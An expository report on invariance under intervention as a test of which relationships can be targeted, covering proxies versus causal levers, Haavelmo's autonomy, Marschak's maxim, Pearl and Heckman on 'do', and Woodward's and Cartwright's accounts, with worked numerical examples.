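# Invariance under Intervention as a Test of Which Relationships Can Safely Be Targeted

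## What it means for a relationship to hold under intervention

A relationship between two quantities holds under intervention if it stays the same when someone changes one of them from outside, instead of leaving it to its usual causes. This property is usually called invariance, though the economists Ragnar Frisch and Trygve Haavelmo wrote of an equation's autonomy. Many relationships lack it. Students with high test scores tend to be more skilled than students with low ones, but a school that raises scores by drilling the format of the test will not make its students more skilled. Anyone who sets a policy, a treatment or a target has to judge in advance which relationships will fail in this way. One approach is to rely only on invariant relationships. Economists began to develop this approach in the 1930s, philosophers took it up in the 1990s, and statisticians turned it into a way of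 analysing data in the 2010s.

### Variables, mechanisms and levers

Most of this literature describes a system as a list of variables with one equation for each. This structural equation gives the variable's value as a function of its direct causes and a noise term, which stands for every influence not on the list. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (Weichwald and Peters, 2020) writes it with := instead of an equals sign because the right-hand side determines the left, not the reverse. Each equation represents one mechanism, the process that sets the variable's value. A variable's direct causes are its parents, and the variables it affects, directly or through other variables, are its descendants.

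An intervention is a change that someone imposes on a variable from outside the system, so that its usual causes no longer fully determine it. The simplest intervention replaces the variable's equation with a constant and leaves all the other equations unchanged. Milder interventions keep the equation and add a term to it. An environment is a setting or period that data come from, such as a school, a country or a decade. Some mechanisms may differ between environments.

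The goal is the quantity people want to change. A proxy is a measurable quantity they use in place of the goal, and a lever is a variable they act on to change the goal. Proxies often make bad levers, but causes make good ones almost by definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes a family of theories on which causes are "handles or devices for manipulating effects".

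### Practice, skill and a test score

A small example shows the difference in numbers. Let X be the amount a student practises, Y the student's skill and Z the student's score on a test, each measured as a distance from the average. The structural equations are

Y := 2X + U

Z := Y + V

where U and V are noise, and X, U and V are independent with variance 1. Skill is the goal, practice is its only parent on the list, and the score is its descendant and its proxy.

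Suppose a researcher sees only skills and scores, and fits a straight line that predicts Y from Z. The slope is the covariance of Y and Z divided by the variance of Z. The variance of Y is 4 + 1 = 5. Because V is independent of Y, the covariance is also 5, and the variance of Z is 5 + 1 = 6. So the slope is 5/6. A student who scores 6 points above another is, on average, 5 points more skilled. This is correct as a forecast.

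Now a school coaches its students in test technique, which adds 6 points to every score, so the equation for the score becomes Z := Y + V + 6. Skill does not change, because the equation for Y does not contain Z. Anyone who planned the programme using the slope of 5/6 would have expected skill to rise by 5, but the actual gain would be 0.

By contrast, the slope of Y on X stays at 2 if the school doubles everyone's practice, assigns practice by lot or lets the keen students do far more than the rest, because each extra unit of practice adds 2 units of skill however it came about.

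A third prediction rule uses both practice and the score, and works out to X + Z/2. The table gives all three rules before and after various changes.

| What changes | Y from X | Y from Z | Y from X and Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2X | 5Z/6 | X + Z/2 |
| Practice varies more (variance 4) | 2X | 17Z/18 | X + Z/2 |
| Coaching adds 6 to every score | 2X | 5Z/6 − 5 | X + Z/2 − 3 |
| Coaching adds unequal amounts, at random (mean 0, variance 4) | 2X | Z/2 | 5X/3 + Z/6 |
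| Better teaching: each unit of practice adds 3 to skill | 3X | 10Z/11 | 3X/2 + Z/2 |

Predictive accuracy does not show which rule will still hold after an intervention. Before any change, the rule based on practice alone has an error variance of 1, the rule based on the score alone has 5/6, and the rule based on both has 1/2. The score predicts skill better than practice does, but changing the score does not change skill. Weichwald and Peters give a more extreme example of the same chain, in which the last variable is 10 times the goal plus a little noise. That variable predicts the goal with an error variance of about 0.01, compared with 1 for the true cause, but intervening on it does not affect the goal.

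More data from the same school would not reveal the direction of causation either. In a reversed model, scores come first with variance 6, skill is 5/6 of the score plus noise of variance 5/6, and practice is 2/5 of skill plus noise of variance 1/5. If all the noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped), this model produces exactly the same joint distribution of practice, skill and scores as the original, but in it, raising a score by 6 would raise skill by 5. The two models are observationally equivalent, so only an intervention or an outside assumption can distinguish them.

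### From causes to stability

This report examines the claim that invariance under intervention identifies the relationships one can safely act on. The claim has two parts, which differ greatly in strength. The first is that a goal's relation to its direct causes stays the same when people intervene elsewhere in the system. The second is that if a relation has proved stable, it is causal.

The inference from causation to stability is old and nearly trivial. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, traces it to a 1943 paper by Haavelmo and proves it in two sentences. Given the values of Y's parents, the distribution of Y depends only on the function in its structural equation and the distribution of its noise. If neither differs between environments, the distribution of Y given its parents stays the same, however much the parents themselves vary.

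Bühlmann requires that the environment neither act directly on Y nor change the mechanism that leads from the causes to Y. *Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables* (Borriero, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) requires that the function and the noise distribution be the same in every environment, and that the noise be independent of the parents. People tend to forget the independence condition. Suppose that skill is given by Y := 2X + U, where X is practice, and that motivated students both practise more and learn more from each lesson, so that X and U have a covariance of 1/2. A regression of skill on practice then gives a slope of 2.5. If the school assigns practice at random, the link between motivation and practice disappears and the slope drops to 2. The structural equation is the same in both cases, but the first slope mixed the effect of practice with the effect of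 motivation.

A relationship can remain stable even when some variables are unrecorded. If practice affects skill through an intermediate step that nobody measures, practice counts as a direct cause of skill among the recorded variables. Borriero and colleagues prove that this relationship remains stable as long as no one intervenes on the hidden step and there is no hidden common cause. Omitted causes create problems when they vary between environments. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) point out in *Causal inference using invariant prediction* that an incomplete set of direct causes may fail to give a stable prediction, as may a set that replaces a direct cause with an indirect one. A true cause can therefore look unstable because other causes are missing from the set.

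### From stability to causes

People looking for variables to intervene on need the converse, since they usually start from data and have no list of parents. Bühlmann writes that nobody had considered it until Peters and colleagues did. That is fair for statistics, but in philosophy Nancy Cartwright had published a proof for a restricted class of systems in 2003.

In *Two Theorems on Invariance and Causality*, Cartwright considers linear systems without noise. An equation that is true in such a system is tested by replacing the laws that normally set a variable on its right-hand side with one that sets the variable to a chosen value, then checking whether the equation is still true. Cartwright proves that the equation states a causal law if and only if it passes this test for all its right-hand variables, singly and in combination. The result depends on replacing laws, because if the values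 change while the laws stay the same, every true equation passes, including one that links two effects of a common cause. Without noise, the school example becomes Y := 2X and Z := Y, and the equation "skill equals score" holds at every level of practice as long as nobody changes the marking.

Kawalec, in *Cartwright's Theorem and Procedural Approach to Causality*, accepts that the theorem can be proved but objects that scientists never get to inspect the laws. They have a model, and inferring causal correctness from invariance relies on assumptions in that model that are hard to check. Kawalec borrows an example from the statistician David Freedman. Researchers at various times blamed cervical cancer on tissue irritation, syphilis, herpes and chlamydia. Confounding (the influence of a common cause they had not taken into account) had misled them, and the cause now appears to be certain types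 of human papillomavirus. Sorting this out took molecular biology as well as epidemiology, which suggests that a stability test should seldom be the only evidence.

The converse can fail with noisy data even when the model is right. In the simplest case, the environments are identical. Peters and colleagues note that if the variables are also jointly Gaussian, every set of predictors looks stable. Ten schools with the same practice habits and the same test would all have a slope of 5/6 from score to skill, but their agreement would not be evidence that the slope holds under intervention.

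It is harder to spot when environments differ in the wrong variables. In the table, the rule X + Z/2 does not change when practice becomes more variable. A researcher who compared schools that differed only in practice would find the rule stable across all of them and twice as accurate as the rule based on practice alone. But it includes the score, which causes nothing here, so its predictions would be 3 points too high at the first school to introduce coaching. Its coefficient on X, which is 1, is also only half the true effect of practice, because the other half reaches the prediction through the score.

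Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, shows which sets of predictors are stable when no environment interferes with the mechanism of Y. They are exactly the sets that contain all the parents of Y and none of its descendants, provided the environments meet two further conditions, either of which can fail while the other holds. First, the environments must disturb the system in a way that makes every set containing a descendant unstable, as coaching does when the set contains the score. Second, they must move the parents enough that leaving any one of them out also makes the set unstable.

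Even when both hold, the parents are only the smallest of the stable sets. Adding a student's height to practice leaves the prediction of skill as stable as before, because height adds no information about skill once practice is known, assuming the two are otherwise unrelated. In simulations with eight candidate variables, three of them parents, Patel's test accepted sets with such a variable added between 92 and 100 per cent of the time, as the theory predicts.

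The condition on parents can fail in ordinary systems. Patel gives the example of saturation, where a shift in one cause pushes the goal up to a ceiling and shifts in the other causes no longer show. Peters and colleagues give an example of cancellation. Suppose Y is A + B plus noise, and B is −A plus noise, with the noise in A and in B having the same distribution. An experimenter who sets A to 0 in one run and B to 0 in another will find that the distribution of Y never changes, and might conclude that neither matters, although both are direct causes of Y. Setting B to any value other than its usual average of 0 would have shifted the distribution of Y. Peters and colleagues prove that the causes in a linear Gaussian system can be identified if, for every variable except Y, there is an experiment that fixes that variable alone at a value other than its usual mean, but few people outside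 the laboratory will ever have that many experiments.

### Stable under which changes

Weichwald and Peters insist that invariance should always be understood with respect to a certain set of changes. The slope of 2 from practice to skill stays the same under every change in the table to practice or to the test. Better teaching raises it to 3 because teaching alters the mechanism that produces skill. Practice is still a cause of skill, but a forecast based on the slope of 2 is good for one set of policies and bad for another.

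Researchers have usually seen fewer changes than may occur in the future. Bühlmann uses one set for the environments in the data and a larger one for those still unobserved. If the data come from ten countries, for example, the unobserved environments could be all the other countries in the world, and a statistical test covers only the ten. *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning* (2024) uses the term "pragmatic direct causes" for variables that the observed environments have given no reason to reject. These can be treated as direct causes if future interventions affect only variables that people have already intervened on, because the average of the goal given those variables will not shift. For example, the rule X + Z/2 would work for a school system as long as nobody there coached for the test.

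Applying the idea starts with writing down the relationship, the changes it must survive and how stable the decision needs it to be. The next step is to consider whether people may respond to the intervention, whether it may disturb other mechanisms or affect variables it was not meant to change, and whether feedback may alter its effect before the system settles, since any of these can break the relationship. It then makes sense to examine data from past policy changes or from several environments, and to ask how much accuracy is worth giving up for stability and how far beyond the tested range the relationship will hold. The design of scoring rules and of AI reward models, which are trained on human judgements to score an AI system's outputs, comes last because it draws on all of these checks.

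## Writing down the relationship and the changes it must survive

In the school example, the slope of 2 from practice to skill held when the timetable or the test changed and failed when the teaching improved. Before looking at any data, anyone who plans to rely on such a number should write down the equation and the changes under which it has to hold. Econometricians, who fit economic equations to data, worked out how to do this between 1938 and 1962. Most of them wanted to help governments plan, and they had only economic records to work from, not experiments.

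### Relations that merely fit

In July 1938 a conference met in Cambridge to discuss the equations that Jan Tinbergen had fitted to business cycles for the League of Nations. In a memorandum for the conference, Ragnar Frisch distinguished two kinds of equations that could not be told apart using Tinbergen's statistics. Some equations describe only how quantities moved together while the whole economy ran in its usual way. Others, which Frisch called autonomous, describe one part of the economy and stay true when other parts change.

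An equation without autonomy can fit perfectly. Suppose that butter sales equal 100 − 2 × price + 3 × income, and that in every year on record income happened to equal price + 10. Substituting for income gives sales = 130 + price. Both equations fit every recorded year exactly, so the records give no reason to prefer the longer one. Now a tax adds 5 to the price and leaves incomes unchanged. The shorter equation forecasts that sales will rise by 5, but they fall by 10.

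The word soon had more than one meaning. In a discussion printed in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, the statistician Herman Wold said that Frisch had meant a feature, such as a parameter, that stays the same when other things change. Tjalling Koopmans used the word for a whole equation that one can move from one model to another. In the butter example, the −2 is autonomous in Frisch's sense.

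### The car and its throttle

Trygve Haavelmo, Frisch's student and assistant, went to the United States in 1939 while trying to find out how economists could test their laws against data. Bjerkholt and Dupont-Kieffer recount in *Ragnar Frisch and the Probability Approach* that this effort resulted in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944). Haavelmo's text contains the best-known illustration of autonomy.

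Someone tests a car on a flat, dry road and records the top speed for each position of the accelerator pedal. The record may be very accurate, and a driver could use it to hold a chosen speed on that road. But a person who knew nothing about cars would learn nothing from it about how a car works, and the record may become wrong as soon as any working part changes.

To see which changes break the relationship between pedal and speed, suppose some made-up numbers. The engine pulls with 40 units of force for each millimetre the driver presses the pedal (P), and air and road resist with 10 units for each kilometre per hour of speed (V). (Real air resistance rises faster with speed, but the argument is the same.) The car settles at the speed where pull equals resistance, so 40P = 10V, which gives V = 4P.

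| What changes | Pull | Resistance | Steady speed | Speed at P = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40P | 10V | 4P | 80 |
| A hill adds 200 units of resistance | 40P | 10V + 200 | 4P − 20 | 60 |
| A roof rack catches the wind | 40P | 16V | 2.5P | 50 |
| The engine wears | 30P | 10V | 3P | 60 |

The equation for pull survives the hill and the roof rack, and the equation for resistance survives wear in the engine. The equation for speed combines the two, so each of the three changes breaks it. Haavelmo called such a combination confluent. The laws of thermodynamics and friction survive all three changes. They apply to the worn engine as much as to the new one, so an engineer who knew them and measured the worn parts could work out why 40 had become 30.

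Haavelmo defined a relation's degree of autonomy using every structure (a complete set of equations) that might describe the system in any conceivable situation, weighted by importance or credibility. The larger the share of these structures in which a relation holds, the greater its autonomy. If the four rows of the table are the whole class and count equally, the equation for pull holds in 3/4 of it, the one for resistance in 1/2 and the one for speed in 1/4. For a driver who lives on a plain and owns no roof rack, only the first and last rows matter, so resistance scores 1, while pull and speed both score 1/2. The ranking therefore depends on which structures are included, which can't be determined from the equations. The philosopher James Woodward later developed a related idea of degrees of invariance.

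Haavelmo wrote that a confluent relation never has more autonomy than the relations behind it, which is true except when changes in those relations happen to cancel out. For example, if wear cut the pull to 30P and a sleeker body cut the resistance to 7.5V, both component equations would change but the speed would still be 4P.

He also distinguished a relationship's autonomy, which is whether it would hold under changes that could happen, from its persistence, which also depends on which changes did happen. A rule for predicting a car's speed on a plain may work perfectly for years because the car has never been driven on a hill.

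### When the change is the policy itself

Haavelmo took an economic example from the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell. Prices rise when banks lend below a "normal" rate of interest, the rate at which firms borrow exactly what households save, and fall when banks lend above it. Suppose that inflation, in per cent a year, is 2 × (normal rate − bank rate), and that banks protect their reserves by raising their rate by half a point a year for each point of inflation. Inflation then equals twice the yearly rise in the bank rate, so in the recorded data prices rise whenever the bank rate rises.

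A government that wanted higher prices and trusted this record would order the banks to raise their rate. But with the normal rate unchanged, each extra point would lower inflation by 2 points. The relation in the record depended on the banks' old rule, which the order replaces. Haavelmo added that no formal method identifies the right equation here, since someone who started from a different theory could conclude that the other equation was stable.

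### Two equations at once

Haavelmo's other central paper appeared in 1943, though the monograph had by then been circulating in duplicated form, according to Hoover (2012), in *On the Reception of Haavelmo's Econometric Thought*. It deals with quantities that determine each other. In a simplified version, with every quantity measured as a distance from its average, the equations are

C := R/2 + e

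R := C + I

where C is consumption, R is income, I is investment and e stands for everything else that affects consumption. Let I and e be independent with variance 1. Solving the pair gives R = 2e + 2I and C = 2e + I. The covariance of the two is 6 and the variance of R is 8, so a regression of consumption on income has a slope of 3/4. The equation has 1/2. The regression slope is larger because consumption also feeds into income.

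Haavelmo explained what the 1/2 means by turning from forecasting to government planning. Suppose the government holds income at a chosen level by adjusting its own spending, G. The income equation becomes R := C + I + G, and the consumption equation stays the same. If the government holds income 4 above its average, consumption will on average be 2 above its own, and G has to be 2. A planner who used 3/4, the slope in the data, and expected average investment would have budgeted for 1.

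Pearl (2014), in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, describes the 1/2 as the slope one would find in an experiment that controlled income. He writes E(Y | do(x)) for the average of Y when an experiment sets X to x, and E(Y | x) for the average among cases in which X happened to equal x. The distinction took decades to settle. In 1992 the economist Arthur Goldberger and the statistician Nanny Wermuth disputed what such coefficients mean, and each quoted Haavelmo against the other.

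The example, in which the 1/2 carries over to the new regime but the 3/4 does not, also shows that anyone claiming invariance has to specify what stays the same. Haavelmo made this point in the *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, where he noted that a parameter may carry over from the old regime to the new while the average of y for a given x changes.

### How much of the structure a question needs

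The Cowles Commission, an American research group, turned Haavelmo's ideas into a standard method. In its 1953 volume, Jacob Marschak asked how much of a structure a policymaker needs to know, using the example of a tax on a monopolist.

In a numerical example, buyers will take q units at a price of 100 − q, each unit costs 20 to make, and the tax is t per unit. The firm's profit is (80 − q − t)q, which is greatest at q = 40 − t/2.

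Suppose the government has already tried taxes of 0, 10 and 20 and seen outputs of 40, 35 and 30. It can then predict that a tax of 16 will leave an output of 32 and raise 512, without knowing anything about demand or costs. Leamer (1985) states the general rule that once someone has directly tested a modification, the observed correlations can guide further modifications without any theory.

If the tax has always been 0, no such line exists, but the government still needs only the present output and one parameter of the model, the steepness of the demand curve. Suppose the firm's costs once rose from 20 to 30, and output fell from 40 to 35 while the price rose from 60 to 65. The price therefore rises by 1 for each unit the firm withholds. Given that steepness, a tax of t lowers output by t/2, and the forecast output for a tax of 16 is again 32. This assumes that the firm treats a tax like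 any other cost and that the tax does not change what buyers will pay.

Marschak's maxim, as economists call it, is that a policy decision needs only a combination of parameters, which can often be identified without identifying each parameter separately. *On the origin and meta-principles of causal inference* (Kawalec, 2017) quotes Pearl's wording of the maxim.

A different policy may need a different combination. Suppose a second firm's buyers pay 120 − q and its unit cost is 40. Its output is also 40 − t/2, so we cannot tell the two firms apart from records of tax and output. If the government now drops the tax and caps the price at 55, the first firm sells 45 units and the second sells 65.

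Leonid Hurwicz made this dependence part of the definition of a structure in 1962. As Sims (2002) explains in *Structural VAR's*, Hurwicz called a model structural if people can use it to predict the effects of interventions of known types. People must be able to tell which part of the model each intervention changes, and the changed model must be accurate afterwards. On this definition, q = 40 − t/2 is structural for changes in the tax but not for a price cap.

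The list of interventions may have to include the order in which they happen. Haavelmo described a consumer whose plans depend on their current situation. Such a person might buy 10 units at a price of 5 and cut back to 8 when the price rises to 6. When the price returns to 5, they might buy only 9 because they have learned to manage with less. A forecast that was right about the drop to 8 would then be wrong if it were reversed to predict a return to 10.

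### Whether such relations can be found

Haavelmo called the search for highly autonomous relations an art that relies on intuition and factual knowledge, and he did not promise that economists would succeed. He worried, among other things, that a factor could have a large potential influence but show none in the data because it had hardly moved. If an economy had a great many such factors, each usually still but occasionally changing sharply, a simple equation would keep failing, and passive observation could never establish a better one.

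He thought experience suggested the opposite, since economists soon run out of important factors to name and many of those they do name turn out not to matter. He was more troubled that data often look simpler than theory suggests, which leads researchers to drop terms that would have explained a later break, as with income in the butter example. Hoover and Juselius point out in *Experiments, Passive Observation and Scenario Analysis* that a variable that never varied does not prevent researchers from describing the past, but makes it much harder to predict what will happen when someone changes it.

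Heckman (1999) reports in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics* that by the mid-1960s many economists considered the Cowles programme an intellectual success and an empirical failure. He also judges that the structural models that followed have yielded few stable structural parameters from economic data. *Macroeconomics and Reality* (Sims 1980) had already questioned the basis of the method, doubting that theory supplied as many restrictions on large models as their builders assumed. Rust's *The Limits of Inference with Theory*, a review of a book defending structural work, acknowledges that truly policy-invariant parameters may not exist.

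Hoover gives a different history, in which the Cowles economists treated a theory as a plausible mechanism that nobody was currently disputing, and later generations turned this into dogma. The Cowles economists also largely neglected autonomy. Marschak took it up, but it became a major concern only in 1976, when Robert Lucas argued that people change their behaviour when policy changes. Lucas credited Marschak and did not mention Haavelmo. Hoover and Juselius also reject Heckman's picture of Haavelmo as someone who imposed theory on the data.

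The two sides are partly answering different questions. Hoover's history concerns what Haavelmo meant, and it does not supply the stable parameters that Heckman found missing. But Heckman had an ambitious goal in mind: parameters that would work for a variety of policies, including untried ones. A school or a tax office is usually considering one policy, and by Marschak's maxim it needs much less.

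### Two ways to write an intervention

Haavelmo represented the government's action by adding G to the income equation. In 1960 Robert Strotz and Herman Wold proposed representing an intervention by deleting the equation for the variable it sets, and Pearl's do(x) denotes that deletion. Heckman and Pinto (2014), in *Causal Analysis After Haavelmo*, instead define effects through a hypothetical model in which some inputs vary while the others stay fixed. They also discuss the limits of methods that use only a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect.

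Pearl replied in *Reflections on Heckman and Pinto's "Causal Analysis After Haavelmo"* (2013), before their paper came out. He says that their "fix" operation amounts to randomising a variable and then looking at the cases with a given value, and that it is logically equivalent to "do". In the consumption example, both operations give a slope of 1/2, because consumption no longer feeds back into income whether the government holds income constant or sets it by lot.

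The disagreement over graphs is more substantial. Suppose that a lottery offers places on a training course, that some winners decline and some losers get in another way, and that unrecorded traits affect both who trains and what they later earn. The lottery affects earnings only through training. Researchers still cannot calculate the average effect of training on the whole group from such data without assuming something about the form of the equations, for example that training adds the same amount to everyone's wage. A graph contains no such assumption, which Heckman and Pinto consider a major limitation. Pearl replies that researchers chose graphs to see what they could learn without restricting the equations, and that anyone may add restrictions afterwards. He adds that the rules for reasoning with "do" are complete, meaning that if they yield no answer, no other method will find one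 without stronger assumptions.

Pearl is more convincing about notation, since he shows that the two operations support the same conclusions. But Heckman and Pinto are right that economists often need more than the arrows in a causal diagram, so anyone writing down a claim about a lever should also record the assumed form of the equation.

### A lever claim written out

The practice example from the school gives a claim of manageable size.

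| Part of the claim | Statement |
|---|---|
| Relation | Y := 2X + U, a straight line with the same slope for every student |
| Lever | X, practice, which the school raises by lengthening a supervised session |
| Goal | Y, average skill at the end of the year |
| Permitted changes | Average practice up or down by at most 1 unit; any rule for who practises more; any change to the test or its marking |
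| Changes not covered | New teaching methods; a different intake of students; anything else that alters U |

The claim is that if the school raises average practice by 1 unit, average skill will rise by 2. The school needs to know only the slope, not the average of U, as long as that average stays the same. Because 2 is the effect of setting practice, the slope of 2.5 that motivation can produce in existing records would not contradict the claim.

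Pearl makes whoever asks the question responsible for describing the action, and the description matters here. If the school pays for the longer sessions by doubling its class sizes, practice may rise by exactly 1 unit, but the teaching will probably change too, so the forecast of 2 would no longer apply.

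## Deciding how much stability to require

The school chose how many changes the slope of 2 from practice to skill has to remain stable under. Hardly any relationship outside physics would qualify if the school required stability under every conceivable change, but if it required too little, the link between score and skill would qualify too.

In *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, Woodward (2000) argued that a generalisation explains if it would still hold under at least some interventions on its variables, and that it explains better the more changes it holds under. He was arguing against philosophers who divided general statements into laws of nature, which explain things, and accidents, which do not. Explaining an outcome means showing how it would have differed if something else had been different, which is also what someone choosing a variable to target wants to know.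 Haavelmo's relation between pedal and speed meets the minimum requirement because pressing the pedal changes the speed, but it ranks low because it fails on a hill or when the engine is worn.

### Four conditions on an intervention

So far, this report has counted any change imposed from outside as an intervention. Woodward defines the term more narrowly, to describe a change clean enough to show whether X affects Y. His two examples are a trial in which an experimenter gives a drug to some patients and not to others, and a barometer in a region where air pressure is the only cause of both the reading and the storms. The table lists his four conditions and some ways to violate them.

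| Condition | Violation in the drug trial | Violation with the barometer |
|---|---|---|
| M1: the intervention changes X, and is solely responsible for that change | Patients in the untreated group buy the drug themselves | The needle slips free and follows the air pressure again |
| M2: the claim under test says that this change in X will change Y | The dose is too small for the claim to predict any effect | The needle moves between two readings that forecast the same weather |
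| M3: the intervention affects Y only through X, and does not alter how Y depends on its other causes | Patients who know they are getting the drug become hopeful, and hope helps them recover | Someone moves the needle by lowering the air pressure |
| M4: the intervention is not correlated with other causes of Y | The treated patients were healthier to begin with | An assistant lowers the needle only on days when the pressure is falling |

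M3 and M4 make an exception for causes that lie on the path from the intervention through X to Y. If the drug works by killing a bacterium, treatment will be correlated with the bacterium's death, which causes recovery, but the exception allows this correlation. The second half of M3 is a form of modularity, the assumption that one can change each mechanism without changing the others.

An experimenter can meet all four conditions with the barometer by letting a random number generator choose a high or low reading and nailing the needle there. Storms will then come as often with low readings as with high ones, so the reading no longer predicts them, though it did before. A natural process that meets the conditions is also an intervention, and is called a natural experiment.

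Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) defines an intervention more strictly, and McCain's *Interventionism Defended* (2015) sets out that definition in full. The intervention must act as a switch, so that X no longer depends on any of its other causes. If a school adds an hour of supervised practice but keen students still do extra at home, the change can meet the conditions from 2000 but not this one. The older definition is usually enough for choosing what to target, and in the school example the slope is 2 under either definition.

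### The lever and its background

A relationship that holds when outside conditions change may still fail when someone intervenes on one of its variables. Woodward's example is the statement that all the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on 8 January 1999 are dimes. If true, it would have stayed true wherever Mars was and whoever led China, but a penny added to the pocket would not have turned into a dime. Almost any statement stays true through many changes that have nothing to do with it, so a long record of stability under such changes can't show that a relationship will hold under intervention.

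Anyone choosing a variable to target should first require that the relationship hold when that variable is changed in the planned direction and by roughly the planned amount. Whether the relationship also holds under other background conditions is worth asking only after that. *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions* gives the example of Samantha, who never learns to read because her genes give her dark skin and her racist society denies schooling to people with dark skin. Changing those genes would change her literacy, so the relationship meets the first requirement, but it would disappear in a society that sent everyone to school. Changing the background condition, the denial of schooling, would be a far better way to improve literacy than changing genes.

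How much background stability to require depends mostly on how long the policy will run. A school that plans longer practice sessions for one year, with the same teachers and a similar intake, needs the slope to hold through very few changes. If it plans to keep them for ten years, the slope must hold through many more, including changes of staff and curriculum. A ministry that wants to copy the scheme elsewhere is concerned instead with what Woodward calls scope, which is how many systems the relationship holds for. A formula for how one spring stretches can be highly invariant for that spring even if it fits no other spring. In the same way, a school can rely on its own slope without knowing whether other schools share it.

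### Degrees of invariance

Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, list seven ways in which one generalisation can be more invariant than another. Their main example is a regression of a plant's height on the water and fertiliser it receives. With made-up numbers, it might be

height = 2 × water + 3 × fertiliser + U

with height in centimetres, water in litres over a 12-week season, fertiliser in grams and U for everything else. This is no law of nature, but it passes the minimum if 5 extra litres really would add about 10 centimetres over some range, say from 10 to 30 litres.

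The most obvious improvement is an equation that also works at 5 or 40 litres, or that gives more accurate heights within the old range. The equation should also hold throughout its range. Hitchcock and Woodward would not count a wildly oscillating formula as explanatory at all if it gave the right height at 20, 27 and 34 litres and the wrong one everywhere in between. They suggest requiring that an equation hold for all values near the present one. This requirement suits planners because they rarely hit a target amount exactly.

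The equation can also fail because of how the grower applies the water. A high-pressure hose may damage the plant, which violates M3. Pouring on all 24 litres on the last day of the season is a less clear case, but it will not have the same effect as 2 litres a week. Hitchcock and Woodward think it matters little whether one says that the last-day watering is not an intervention, or that it is an intervention under which the equation fails. Either way, the grower has to specify the method of delivery or replace the seasonal total with twelve weekly amounts.

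They consider turning background conditions into variables perhaps the most fundamental improvement. An equation that is sensitive to its background has left out something the outcome depends on. Galileo's law of falling bodies works near the surface of the earth but fails on Mars. Newton's laws still hold there because they include the planet's mass and radius. Likewise, if the plant equation fails in cold summers, the remedy is to add temperature.

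These improvements can conflict. A theory of how plants grow would hold under far more changes than the regression, but it might predict heights in a particular greenhouse less accurately.

### When neither range contains the other

Some pairs of relationships are easy to rank by invariance. The ideal gas law links a gas's pressure, volume and temperature, and it breaks down when the size of the molecules and the attraction between them start to matter. The van der Waals equation adds terms for both. It holds wherever the ideal gas law does and in some conditions where that law fails, so Woodward can call it more invariant without measuring the range of conditions in which each holds.

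This gives only a partial ranking, because many ranges overlap without one containing the other. Suppose two equations for plant height are both correct at the present 20 litres and 20°C. Equation A holds from 10 to 30 litres and from 18 to 22°C. Equation B holds from 18 to 22 litres and from 10 to 30°C. Neither is more invariant. A grower with a heated greenhouse who wants to try 28 litres needs A, and a farmer who will stay close to 20 litres but can't control the weather needs B. A farmer who wants to try 28 litres outdoors can't rely on either.

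Woodward adds that some changes matter more than others, depending on the subject. Physicists expect their basic laws to hold at any place and time. Economists do not worry that brain surgery could make a selfish person generous, but they do worry if a relationship fails as soon as people get new information or face new prices. For someone choosing what to target, the important changes are those the policy will bring about and those likely to happen while it runs. A relationship that holds under these changes is stable enough, even if it fails under many others, though this is harder to show when the policy goes beyond amounts anyone has tried.

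### Circularity and missing variables

The definition of an intervention relies on the idea of a cause, so using interventions to explain causation looks circular. Woodward accepts that his account can't reduce causation to anything non-causal, but he denies that the circle is vicious. To judge whether the nail is a fair test, one has to know that it moves the needle and that the random numbers are unrelated to air pressure, but not whether readings cause storms. People learn about unknown causes from experiments, which would be impossible if they needed the answer first.

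The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Causation and Manipulability* describes Glynn's attempt to keep the structural equations and remove the circularity. The philosopher Michael Strevens raised a more practical problem. Finding out whether something is an intervention requires finding out what it causes, which may take another intervention, and so on. In practice the chain stops at a causal claim people already accept, such as that a random number generator does not affect the weather. A stability test therefore always relies on some causal knowledge from outside the test.

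Strevens's main criticism was that Woodward had defined a cause relative to a list of variables, so the same thing might be a cause on one list and not on another. Woodward replied in 2008 that anything that counts as a cause on some list is a cause, whatever the list. This reply works only if adding variables never removes a cause. As a counterexample, Strevens imagined a bungling experimenter who wants to know whether bottled water causes heart disease. The experimenter feeds people salty food to make them drink more water, and heart disease rises along with water consumption. Strevens argued that on a short list the salty food counts as an intervention and the water as a cause. Adding hardened arteries to the list shows that the salt caused the heart disease by a route that didn't involve the water.

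McCain replies that the salty food is not an intervention even if the only variables listed are salt, water and disease. If people get a fixed amount of water and varying amounts of salt, their rate of disease still changes, so the salt must affect disease by a route that bypasses the water. McCain seems right, but the bungling experimenter never ran that second experiment. It therefore helps to list the means of intervention as a variable too, and to vary it while holding the lever fixed. A trial that compares dummy pills with no pills does this, because nobody gets the drug and any effect on recovery comes from the treatment's other features.

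### Changing the laws or only the values

Philosophers use "intervention" in two senses. In one, which Cartwright's first theorem uses, an intervention replaces the law that sets a variable. In the other, the laws stay the same and the variable changes because some outside cause of it changes. Cartwright also distinguishes two meanings of invariance and two of a correct causal claim, so the thesis that invariance is a mark of causation has eight versions. She settles three of the eight, finding two true, with caveats, and one false.

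The false one combines changes in value with the ordinary meaning of invariance. Every true equation passes that test, so for changes in value Cartwright replaces invariance with correct prediction. The researcher changes the outside cause of one variable, holds all other outside causes fixed, and checks whether the equation predicts the resulting change in the goal. In her second set of theorems, Cartwright proves that a regression equation's coefficients are causally correct if and only if the equation passes this test for every variable on its right-hand side.

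The barometer example shows why the other causes have to stay fixed. Let air pressure be A, the reading A + u and the strength of storms −A + v, where A, u and v are independent with variance 1. Regressing storm strength on the reading gives a slope of −1/2. If someone bends the needle so that u rises by 2, the regression predicts that storms will weaken by 1. Storms don't change, so the equation fails the test, as it should. But if u and air pressure both rise by 1, the reading rises by 2 and storms do weaken by 1, so the equation passes even though the reading has no effect on storms.

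The causes that must stay fixed include those nobody has thought of. Cartwright suspects that this is why people put so much weight on deliberate manipulation, since a change made at will seems unlikely to coincide with other changes. But other causes can still change at the same time through coincidence, placebo effects or experimenters' biases, and the right variation sometimes occurs naturally.

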